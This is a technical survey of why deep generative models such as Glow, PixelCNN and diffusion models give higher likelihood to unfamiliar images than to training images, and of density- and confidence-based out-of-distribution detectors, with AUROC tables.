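In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson examined what individual coupling layers compute. Such a layer uses one part of the image, b, to transform the rest, a, into

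(a + t(b)) × exp(s(b))

Training favors large values of s because they raise the volume term. But they also move the output far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low, unless a + t(b) is close to zero, which requires −t(b) to be a good prediction of a. An image therefore gets high likelihood when the layers can accurately predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones.

Small differences in prediction accuracy have a large effect on likelihood. If a typical prediction error is 0.1, a scale of 10 brings the output to about 1. If the error is 0.05, the scale can be 20, which adds one bit to the log-likelihood for that pixel value. Glow's gap of 3,300 bits between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs is about 1.1 bits per value, so errors about half as large on the house numbers would be enough to produce it. In the version of Glow that cannot scale, accurate predictions raise the Gaussian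 term instead, because they leave the outputs closer to zero.

Standard flows hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbors, usually of a similar color. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow called RealNVP on images of clothing, then gave it images of handwritten digits. Its layers predicted the hidden pixels well in both sets of images. The layers' scales were especially large in the background and other areas of uniform color.

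Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of the image in alternating layers, so most hidden pixels had no visible neighbors. The first layer predicted the hidden half poorly, but the next two reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. The network had been trained on clothing, so it could not have guessed one half of a digit from the other. Instead, the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this co-adaptation.

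If this account is right, the inversion should weaken when layers can use neither neighbors nor co-adaptation. To test this, the researchers divided the image into quadrants and had each layer transform one quadrant using only the previous one, so that information took several layers to return to where it started. Clothing then got a higher average likelihood than digits, though faces still scored slightly below house numbers. Narrowing the networks that compute s and t had a similar effect.

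The flows had the capacity to tell datasets apart. When the researchers also trained a flow to lower the likelihood of house numbers, it clearly separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs. But a flow trained to lower the likelihood of faces instead still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs.

Finally, they trained flows on features from EfficientNet, a classifier already trained on ImageNet. These are the AUROC results:

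| Trained on | New inputs | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

EfficientNet produced 1,792 features per image, more than half the number of pixel values, so the smaller dimension probably explains little of the improvement. However, EfficientNet had learned from a large outside collection of labeled photographs, and a flow trained on pixels lacks that information. Replacing pixels with features also changes the entropy and geometry of the data, so the result is compatible with the other explanations too.

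### The entropy identity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from the data instead of the architecture. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q the distribution of new ones and p_θ the model's density. Writing E_P for an average over images from P, and H for entropy, they decompose the gap in average log-likelihood as

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q, p_θ) − KL(P, p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The derivation takes two lines. For any distribution R with density r,

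E_R[log p_θ] = E_R[log r] − E_R[log(r / p_θ)]

= −H(R) − KL(R, p_θ)

Applying this to P and to Q and subtracting gives the identity. Better training can reduce KL(P, p_θ), but it cannot change either entropy. Even an exact model of P gives Q the higher average likelihood if Q's entropy is lower than P's by more than KL(Q, p_θ).

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the entropy is 0.971 bits per toss, and an exact model has KL(P, p_θ) = 0. If the new data consist only of heads, their entropy is zero and KL(Q, p_θ) is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.737 bits per toss. The gap is 0.737 − 0.971 = −0.234 bits per toss, so over 1,000 tosses the log-likelihood of the all-heads sequence is 234 bits higher than the average for sequences from the coin.

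We can partly evaluate the identity for images. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,000 more bits per house-number image than Glow trained on SVHN, so KL(Q, p_θ) is at least about 1,000 bits. Whatever its exact size, it is too small to offset the other terms. Entropy is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so it is unclear how much of the rest comes from entropy and how much from a poor fit to CIFAR-10.

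The identity concerns averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also derive a bound for individual images. If the average log-likelihood of new images is higher by μ, and the variances of the two datasets' log-likelihoods sum to σ², AUROC is at most σ²/μ². When μ is four times σ, AUROC is at most 0.0625.

For a likelihood ratio with a reference model r, the average log ratio on new data is

KL(Q, r) − KL(Q, p_θ)

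The entropy H(Q) has canceled, which can help, but the choice of reference still matters. For the coin, one possible reference treats it as fair and uses 1,000 bits for any sequence. Another is a compressor that stores the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, and then specifies which of the sequences with that many heads occurred.

| 1,000 tosses | Log-likelihood (bits) | Log ratio, fair coin | Log ratio, compressor |
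|---|---|---|---|
| 600 heads | −971 | 29 | 5 |
| All heads | −737 | 263 | −727 |

With the fair coin as the reference, the all-heads sequence still looks more familiar, because the fair coin fits it much worse than it fits ordinary sequences. The compressor stores the all-heads sequence in about 10 bits, so using it as the reference ranks the two sequences correctly. An image compressor can correct the likelihoods of house numbers for the same reason.

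The identity holds for every model and dataset, so no experiment could contradict it. It explains the inversion only if KL(Q, p_θ) is small, and it does not show why that should be the case. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the familiar and new images do not overlap at all, this divergence would be infinite for an exact model. This suggests that estimation error is part of the cause.

### High density with almost no probability

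A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives high density to images of house numbers, yet it does not generate them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the small volume around simple images. The region around such an image can have very high density and still contain almost no probability, like the center of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

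The argument uses local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying on the surface where the data concentrate. A point on a sheet of paper has a local intrinsic dimension of 2, and a point on a thread has 1, even though both are in three-dimensional space. A plain image has a lower local intrinsic dimension than a detailed photograph.

Suppose a model places nearly all its probability on a sheet of width σ and thickness ε, and a small share δ on a distant thread of length σ and thickness ε. The density at the center of the thread, divided by that at the center of the sheet, is about

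δσ / ε

With σ = 1, ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.001, the thread is 100 times as dense, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it. If the new data have k fewer dimensions instead of one, the density ratio becomes δ(σ/ε)^k. With k = 100 and σ/ε = 10, the density could be 10¹⁰ times as high even if δ were 10⁻⁹⁰, which is so small that the model would never generate such an image in practice.

This account predicts inversion only when the new data have lower intrinsic dimension than the training data. Data with higher intrinsic dimension would fill more volume, so if the model assigned them high density, it would also assign them substantial total probability and would generate such images.

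To estimate the intrinsic dimension at an image, Kamkari and colleagues run the flow in its generating direction, from z to the image. They count the independent directions in which a small change in z changes the image by more than a threshold. They set this threshold so that the average count on training images matches an estimate based on those images' nearest neighbors. Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and intrinsic dimension are both high enough. The table gives AUROC results for flows.

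| Trained on | New inputs | Likelihood | Intrinsic dimension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

Intrinsic dimension alone ranks images the wrong way round when the new images are more complex than the training images, so the detector needs both likelihood and intrinsic dimension. With diffusion models, the combined detector raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.064 to 0.944. The improvement was smaller on harder pairs. For flows trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.391 to 0.655 on faces and from 0.521 to 0.562 on CIFAR-100.

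The last column is somewhat optimistic because Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds at each false alarm rate, and finding that pair requires knowing the new images. In all four rows, the result equals that of the better single score, so the combination has in effect picked whichever score works. An operator could instead set each threshold to reject 2.5% of familiar images. This would keep false alarms at or below 5% and catch both kinds of new image, though with a lower detection rate. The estimate of intrinsic dimension is also sensitive to its own threshold. When a fixed value replaced the one matched to the training images, AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.936 to about 0.73.

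*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) supports the link between density and intrinsic dimension. The high-density samples it reports from diffusion models were cartoons or blurry pictures, with less local detail than ordinary samples.

### Noise scaled by similarity

Kim and Yoon had found that adding faint noise to house numbers put them below CIFAR-10 photographs in likelihood. An operator does not know which images are new, so their detector adds noise to every image but adds more to those that look unfamiliar. It works in three steps:

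1. Run every training image through a network already trained on ImageNet, and store its features.
2. For a test image, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored set. Cosine similarity is 1 for features that point in the same direction.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the test image, and compute the flow's likelihood for the result.

The entropy identity motivates the design, because stronger noise raises the entropy of the new images more than that of the familiar ones. Kim and Yoon also tried a version that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise, with a smaller factor of 0.1. These are the AUROC results:

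| Familiar | New | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

Kim and Yoon conclude from the noise-only result that entropy, not meaning, mainly determines a flow's likelihoods. A simpler reading is that the detection comes from the similarity measure. In the noise-only version, the only information the flow receives about the image is the strength of the noise, which depends only on λ. If stronger noise gets lower likelihood, the flow just reproduces the ranking by similarity, with a little added randomness. Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method outperforms similarity alone.

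To show that the flow can contribute something, they replaced λ with random numbers that separated familiar from new images with an AUROC of only 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, adding noise according to these numbers gave an AUROC of 0.816. But the likelihood without noise scored 0.997 on that pair, so the noise made detection much worse. They did not report this test on the inverted pairs, where it would have been more informative.

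### Why inversion is rare in tabular data

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, evaluated a simple flow on 47 tables of measurements. They trained it on half of each table's normal entries and tested it on the other half and the anomalies. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, while the best of the 13 other detectors reached 0.836.

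The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so Kim and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's difficulty. They count a result as inversion only if most other detectors do better by a clear margin, and no table met this condition. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact definition of inversion, because no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table.

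One of their explanations is that tables have fewer dimensions, often under 100, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. If the new data have lower entropy per dimension, the differences can add up across dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to smaller numbers of approximately independent components and trained flows on those:

| Familiar | New | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
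|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

AUROC moved toward 0.5 with fewer components, whether it started above or below. Low dimension can therefore explain why severe inversion is rare in tabular data, but not why flows usually rank anomalies correctly.

Kim and colleagues also point to weaker correlations. They estimate that the ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features is at most 2% for four image datasets, compared with 39% to 81% for four of the tables. Among the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second, 82% had a ratio below 50%, but that figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables.

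The kind of new data may also matter. Anomalies in a table are often scattered errors or rare events, which could have higher entropy than the normal entries. By the entropy identity, they would then tend to receive lower likelihood than the normal entries, as they should, even in many dimensions. Images of house numbers, by contrast, form a coherent and fairly simple set.

Strong correlations between neighboring values also occur outside images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports inversion in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Resampling made the signals smoother, and the smoothest ones received the highest likelihoods. Segments with completely flat channels also received high likelihoods.

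### Evidence that separates the explanations

Plain images are easy to predict from neighboring pixels, have low entropy and can vary in few directions. Each of the three explanations therefore accounts for many of the best-known findings, including the high likelihood of single-color images, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size, and the fact that inversion occurs in only one direction.

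The effect of faint noise is also consistent with all three explanations, because noise makes pixels harder to predict, raises entropy and lets an image vary in every direction. But the effect is evidence against the variance argument. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, confirmed this by reversing the likelihood order of SVHN and CIFAR-10 with noise that raised SVHN's pixel variance by less than 0.1%.

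In the experiments with masks, changing which pixels a layer could use changed whether clothing or digits received higher likelihood, even though the datasets and their entropies stayed the same. By the entropy identity, the change must have come from the divergences, which depend on what the model has learned. Differences in entropy may make inversion possible, but the architecture helps determine whether it happens.

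Lu and colleagues varied the training data instead. They ranked CIFAR-10's test images by likelihood under a model trained on the full dataset. They then retrained the model on only the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood, and finally on the single lowest-likelihood image, which was visually complex. The table gives the rank correlation between each new ranking of the test images and the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranges in the table cover results from two points in training.

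| Model | Least likely 10% | One image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1.00 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.48 |
| iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence | 0.80–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.03 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91–0.98 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

A training set of one image has zero entropy and zero dimension, so a contrast between complex training data and simpler new data cannot explain the ranking. The result fits better with the idea that models learn how neighboring pixels relate, since one detailed picture contains thousands of examples of these relationships. Untrained Glow ranked images somewhat similarly, which suggests that its architecture contributes too. PixelCNN++ is an exception, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the color and texture of the one picture.

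Co-adaptation between coupling layers cannot be the general cause, because iGPT and PixelCNN++ have no coupling layers. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found the same bias toward simple images in rectified flows, which transform noise into images continuously and also have no coupling layers. Prediction from nearby pixels is a more plausible common factor.

The preference for simple images may not be limited to models trained to predict pixels. Lu and colleagues also estimated densities from I-JEPA, a network trained to predict features instead. Ranking CIFAR-10 images from highest estimated density to lowest gave a correlation of 0.58 with ranking them from smallest JPEG file to largest. Lu and colleagues consider the underlying cause an open problem.

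## What a perfect density model could and could not detect

The models in the previous sections all learned their densities imperfectly, and researchers disagree about whether a better model would fix likelihood inversion. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the exact density would not reliably identify unusual inputs, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the inputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the exact density would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, so they attribute the inversion to errors in the trained models.

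### The same data in different coordinates

Transforming every input with an invertible function loses no information. Le Lan and Dinh therefore state the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, such a change of representation should not affect which inputs a detector flags as anomalous.

Density thresholds violate the principle, because the change-of-variables formula that flows use applies to any such function:

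density of f(x) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

In one dimension, the denominator is the slope of f. Converting values to percentiles, as in the earlier Gaussian example, makes f the cumulative distribution function. Its slope at x is p(x), so the new density is p(x) / p(x) = 1. This conversion works for any continuous density, and afterwards a density threshold cannot separate any two inputs.

Other functions can reverse the ranking. Suppose the training data are waiting times that average one minute, with density exp(−x) at x minutes. Fewer than one wait in a thousand lasts longer than 7 minutes.

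| Coordinate | Density at 0.1 minutes | Density at 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.905 | 0.0009 |
| 1 − exp(−x), the cumulative distribution function | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − exp(−2x) | 0.55 | 548 |

In the first row, the short wait has about 1,000 times the density of the long one. In the last row this ratio is reversed, although the waits and their probabilities are the same. The last function squeezes long waits into a tiny interval just below 1, which raises their density.

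Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible function that gives every input a density equal to its score. This function only has to change one of the input's values. The ranking can change even if the overall distribution stays the same. In two or more dimensions, they construct a function that maps a standard Gaussian to a standard Gaussian but swaps the densities of two chosen points. So even if a flow maps familiar images exactly to a Gaussian, that alone does not determine which images land near the center.

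Ordinary choices about how to represent images also affect their densities. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The conversion lowered their log-densities by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. For comparison, Glow's gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was about 1.1 bits per dimension. With all values scaled from 0 to 1, converting a pixel of brightness V and saturation S multiplies its density by 6V²S, so dark and grayish photographs lose the most. Dauncey and colleagues did not report the same figures for SVHN, so their result shows that the conversion can change how individual images rank by density, but not that it would remove the inversion between the datasets.

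The points with the lowest exact density can also differ from those a person would pick out as unusual. Le Lan and Dinh generate an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colors 10 units wide. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark gray, each from a cube 1 unit wide. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume of the white one, so black and white pixels have the same density, about 0.001. Only the dark gray, the rarest of the three, has a lower density, 0.0001, but a person would pick out the white specks. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but only 1/1001 gives these densities.)

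The argument from coordinates does not directly cover discrete data. PixelCNN assigns each digital image a probability, which a reversible re-encoding leaves unchanged, yet it showed the same inversion. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit but note that probabilities depend on which inputs we count as distinct. Li and colleagues give the example of training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a perfect model of breeds gives a typical dog breed a probability of 0.05% and a typical cat breed 5%. This 100-fold difference does not help detect other species.

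### Every detector has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if a detector scores one input at a time and different inputs can share a score, there is some altered data that it can't distinguish from familiar data. This holds even if the detector uses the exact density. We can change how often each of the inputs that share a score occurs without changing the distribution of scores. The detector would then flag the altered data exactly as often as familiar data, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

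Suppose the familiar data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the new data are familiar points with the sign of the second value flipped wherever the two values have different signs. All the new points lie in the two quadrants where the values share a sign, but flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the center or its density under the Gaussian. So neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can do better than guessing. A detector that flags every point in those two quadrants would catch all the new points, but it would also flag half of the familiar ones.

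The proposition means that nobody can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assuming something about the new inputs. Each detector has a different blind spot, so the proposition does not imply that some data escape all of them. It also does not show that data in a given detector's blind spot would arise in practice.

### If the two kinds of data never overlap

Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no input can come from both distributions, because we would not expect a house number even in an infinite supply of CIFAR-10 photographs. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give every house number zero density, and a likelihood threshold would have an AUROC of 1. On this view, a model that assigns house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs has estimated their density wrongly. The explanation from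 typicality, by contrast, allows house numbers to have high density under the true distribution and still almost never occur.

A small error can make a density model assign higher probability to new images than to familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 new ones. A perfect model gives each familiar image a probability of 10⁻⁶. If 1% of the total probability moves to the new images, each of them gets 10⁻⁶, while each familiar image is left with 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The new images are now more likely, although 99% of the model's samples are still familiar and its average log-likelihood has dropped by only 0.01 nats. With 100 new images, moving 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect. In general, moving a share ε of the probability away from the familiar images lowers the average log-likelihood by −log(1 − ε) nats per image, so training for likelihood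 barely penalizes such a small error.

It is harder to establish whether real images differ this much in volume. Dauncey and colleagues show that all of MNIST fits into a region of smooth images that takes up only 10⁻¹¹⁶ of pixel space. This bound is too loose to explain the inversion. A model that put all its probability in that region would reach only 10¹¹⁶ times the density of a uniform distribution, whereas Glow's average on clothing corresponds to about 10¹¹⁹⁰ times. For volume to explain the inversion, the digits would have to occupy a far smaller region, which is plausible but unproven.

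An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct support. They trained PixelCNN++ on clothing in the usual way, then trained other copies that also had to lower the likelihood of digits. With this extra training, the average log-likelihood of clothing fell from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, but AUROC on digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000. Like the flows trained against house numbers in the previous section, the network can separate the two datasets but doesn't learn to do so from ordinary training. The experiment doesn't show how the copies trained against digits would do on other kinds of images.

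The paper's case against typicality is uneven. It argues that if the supports overlapped, no detector could be perfect, which it considers implausible for these datasets. But detection can be nearly perfect despite overlap. Two bell curves 20 standard deviations apart overlap everywhere, yet a threshold halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one input in 10²³. The claim that overlap rules out a perfect detector is also false when the new data have no density of their own. In one of the paper's examples, the familiar points fill a plane and the new ones lie on a diagonal line, so a rule that flags points whose two coordinates are equal would make no errors.

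A better argument is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the all-heads sequence is outside the typical set. Replacing one of the typical sequences with all heads produces a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore cannot justify excluding all heads.

### How far the two positions conflict

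Le Lan and Dinh assume that every possible input has positive density, while Zhang and colleagues assume that the new inputs have zero density. Both arguments can be right under their own assumptions. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies a density by a finite positive factor, so a density of zero stays zero. If house-number images have zero density, no such change can give them a higher density than photographs. The dispute is over whether real datasets overlap, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues themselves call "untestable".

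Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise on either dataset would make them overlap. This is true, but the overlap would hardly affect detection. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and some house number is at a distance of 5 from the closest possible CIFAR-10 photograph. The log-density of the house number would be at least 5² / (2 × 0.01²) = 125,000 nats below the peak of the noise distribution, while that of a typical noisy photograph would be at most about 9,000 nats below it. The change of color coding shifted log-densities by at most about 3,700 nats, far too little to close that gap.

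The exact density would therefore probably separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs in any coordinates used in practice. The argument from coordinates is stronger when the anomalies, such as a rare disease among hospital patients, can occur in the training distribution. The argument also applies to trained flows such as Glow, which give every image a positive density.

### When a density threshold is the best test

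If we knew the distribution q of new inputs as well as the distribution p of familiar ones, the best detector, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, would flag every input whose ratio r(x) = q(x) / p(x) exceeds some threshold t. Suppose another rule has the same false alarm rate. Then the inputs that only the ratio rule flags have the same total probability under p as those that only the other rule flags. But q is more than t times p on the first group and at most t times p on the second, so the ratio rule catches at least as many new inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this ratio does not depend on the loss on the prediction task.

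A density threshold is optimal only if it ranks inputs in the same order as r. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what this requires. Inputs with equal p must also have equal q, and r must fall as p rises. The simplest case is a uniform q, which Bishop assumed in 1994, because r is then a constant divided by p. Uniformity is sufficient but not strictly necessary, as these examples show for familiar data with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

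| New inputs | r(x) | Density threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a wide interval | constant / p(x) | Optimal |
| Bell curve, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | ½ exp(3x²/8) | Optimal |
| Bell curve, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 2 exp(−3x²/2) | Exactly the wrong order |
| Bell curve, mean 2, standard deviation 1 | exp(2x − 2) | Not optimal |

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) uses a case like the third row to argue that likelihood inversion is not a paradox. In the last row, the inputs −2 and 2 have the same familiar density, but r is about 3,000 times higher at 2.

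Uniformity also depends on the coordinates. A threshold on the density of f(x) is a threshold on p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|, so choosing f amounts to guessing that q is proportional to |det ∂f/∂x|. For the waiting times, the coordinate 1 − exp(−2x) has slope 2 exp(−2x), which is the density of waits that average half a minute. If the new waits followed that distribution, the reversed ranking would be correct. Using the cumulative distribution function of the familiar waits as the coordinate amounts to guessing that new waits have the same distribution, in which case no detector could tell the two apart.

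Using density over pixel values to detect new inputs assumes that they are equally likely to be any possible image, and nearly all possible images look like static. This fits Glow's results, since it gives random images very low likelihood but fails to detect house numbers. *FLatS* (2023) extends the criticism to most detectors based on distance from the training data, which also assume that new inputs are uniformly distributed.

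Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the new inputs uniform. For continuous data, this should follow from applying the flattening construction above to q instead of p, but an operator would have to know q to find the right coordinates. The features of a trained classifier may be a better guess at those coordinates than pixels. When Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the diffusion model's likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with about 0.52 for Glow on pixels.

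The ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But the choice of reference density can bring the dependence back. Dauncey and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues build their reference by replacing pixels with uniformly random values, which is a choice made in pixel space. Dauncey and colleagues instead use the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. This gradient does not depend on the coordinates, because changing them only adds a term to the log-likelihood that does not involve the parameters. Their detector beat the typicality test for most combinations of model and dataset.

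### Models that fit worse and detect better

When a density threshold is not the optimal test, a better density model may not be a better detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the last row of the table above. Their model is a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean μ. Setting μ to 0 fits the familiar data exactly, but detection approaches its best as μ goes to minus infinity. The AUROC is 0.855 at μ = 0 and 0.919 at μ = −1, and its limit of 0.921 is the best any detector could achieve. Moving μ away from the new inputs makes the model's density fall steadily from left to right over the data, which is the order r requires.

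They found the same pattern with the features of a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They modeled these features with one Gaussian per class, all sharing a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then gradually blended this matrix into the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together. The fit to familiar images got steadily worse, while detection of images from other classes steadily improved.

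Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those that assigned the lowest likelihood to faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. As the likelihood of faces rose across models, detection AUROC first improved and then fell.

A model that generates images well can still fail to detect unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, which generates detailed ImageNet-style pictures, and scored images by its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. This method detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

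Li and colleagues conclude that measuring an input's density is different from determining whether it is new. The bell curves prove that the two can differ even when the density model is exact. The image experiments don't prove this, because none of their models is exact, and errors outside the familiar data barely affect the likelihood used to compare them.

Zhang and colleagues built an image experiment with a known density by treating a trained Glow model as the true source of familiar images. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples and used CelebA faces as new inputs. The exact density had an AUROC of 0.96. The smaller model fitted the samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.98. The two kinds of data overlap by design, since Glow gives every face a positive density.

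## Low confidence as a detector of unseen image classes

An operator would have to train a density model, but every classifier already outputs a confidence. The ReLU theorem does not show how well this confidence detects the new inputs an operator is most likely to encounter, such as a clear photograph of a fish species missing from the training data.

### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues criticize using confidence in this way, but still write that a plain confidence threshold tends to perform about as well as the best newer methods. Recent benchmarks are less favorable to confidence. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet. The table shows FPR@95 for confidence, the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and the nearest familiar class, and the energy score (the logarithm of the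 sum of the exponentiated logits).

| New images | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 86.4% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| NINCO | 77.3% | 94.1% | 48.8% |
| Textures | 56.5% | 83.7% | 38.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 56.2% | 88.8% | 30.4% |
| iNaturalist | 42.4% | 83.6% | 20.6% |
| *Average* | 63.8% | 88.5% | 44.4% |

SSB-Hard and NINCO contain classes similar to the training classes, and all three scores did worst on them. Confidence easily beat the energy score, which researchers proposed as an improvement on it, but the Mahalanobis distance did better than confidence on every set.

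The ranking of detectors also depends on how the classifier was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that share the ResNet-50 architecture but differ in training method. Confidence ranked low on average, but no detector was best everywhere. The kind of new image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of training method and detector explained another 21%. Several newer detectors did best on the standard version of ResNet-50, which developers commonly use to test them.

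A more accurate classifier is not necessarily better at detecting images from unseen classes. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the standard version's 76%, then fell slightly. Li and colleagues similarly found that, across 54 models of various architectures, the AUROC of confidence rose steadily with accuracy up to about 75%, then varied much more. Some of the highest scores on one test set came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the images treated as new.

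### Drifting toward the average answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that a network's predictions move toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data, which would explain why confidence is often lower on unfamiliar inputs. This constant, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, it assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, which is 10% for each class in CIFAR-10.

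They tested it on eight datasets of images and text. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction for each input and the constant solution. With ten equally common classes, this divergence is 2.30 nats for a prediction made with certainty and 0 for a uniform one. On average, the divergence fell as the inputs became more unusual, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

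The proposed mechanism is that an unfamiliar input's features shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer's weights respond strongly to a few combinations of features that were common in training, and weakly to others. Suppose a familiar input produces the features (5, 0) and a new one produces (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, but if the next layer responds only to the first feature, it passes on 5 for the familiar input and 3 for the new one. After several such layers, little of the new input's signal remains, and the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant solution.

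They also analyzed a simplified case, deep ReLU networks with two classes and no biases. In theory, training leaves each layer of such a network responding to almost a single direction, so the output is close to zero if an input's features have little component along that direction in even one layer. It is a conjecture that this usually happens with new inputs. It might not happen with a photograph of a dog if the network has learned to recognize cats by their fur.

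The experiments are weaker evidence about new classes, because the inputs always belonged to classes the network had learned. These inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and new subtypes of familiar animals. Among the unfamiliar product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only those the network had misclassified. This probably exaggerated the effect, since networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

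Predictions do not always drift toward the constant solution. Handwritten digits altered by an attacker produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from it. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effects in a network that predicted a person's age. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Where the drift does occur, it may be small, since Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier was still fairly confident about pure noise.

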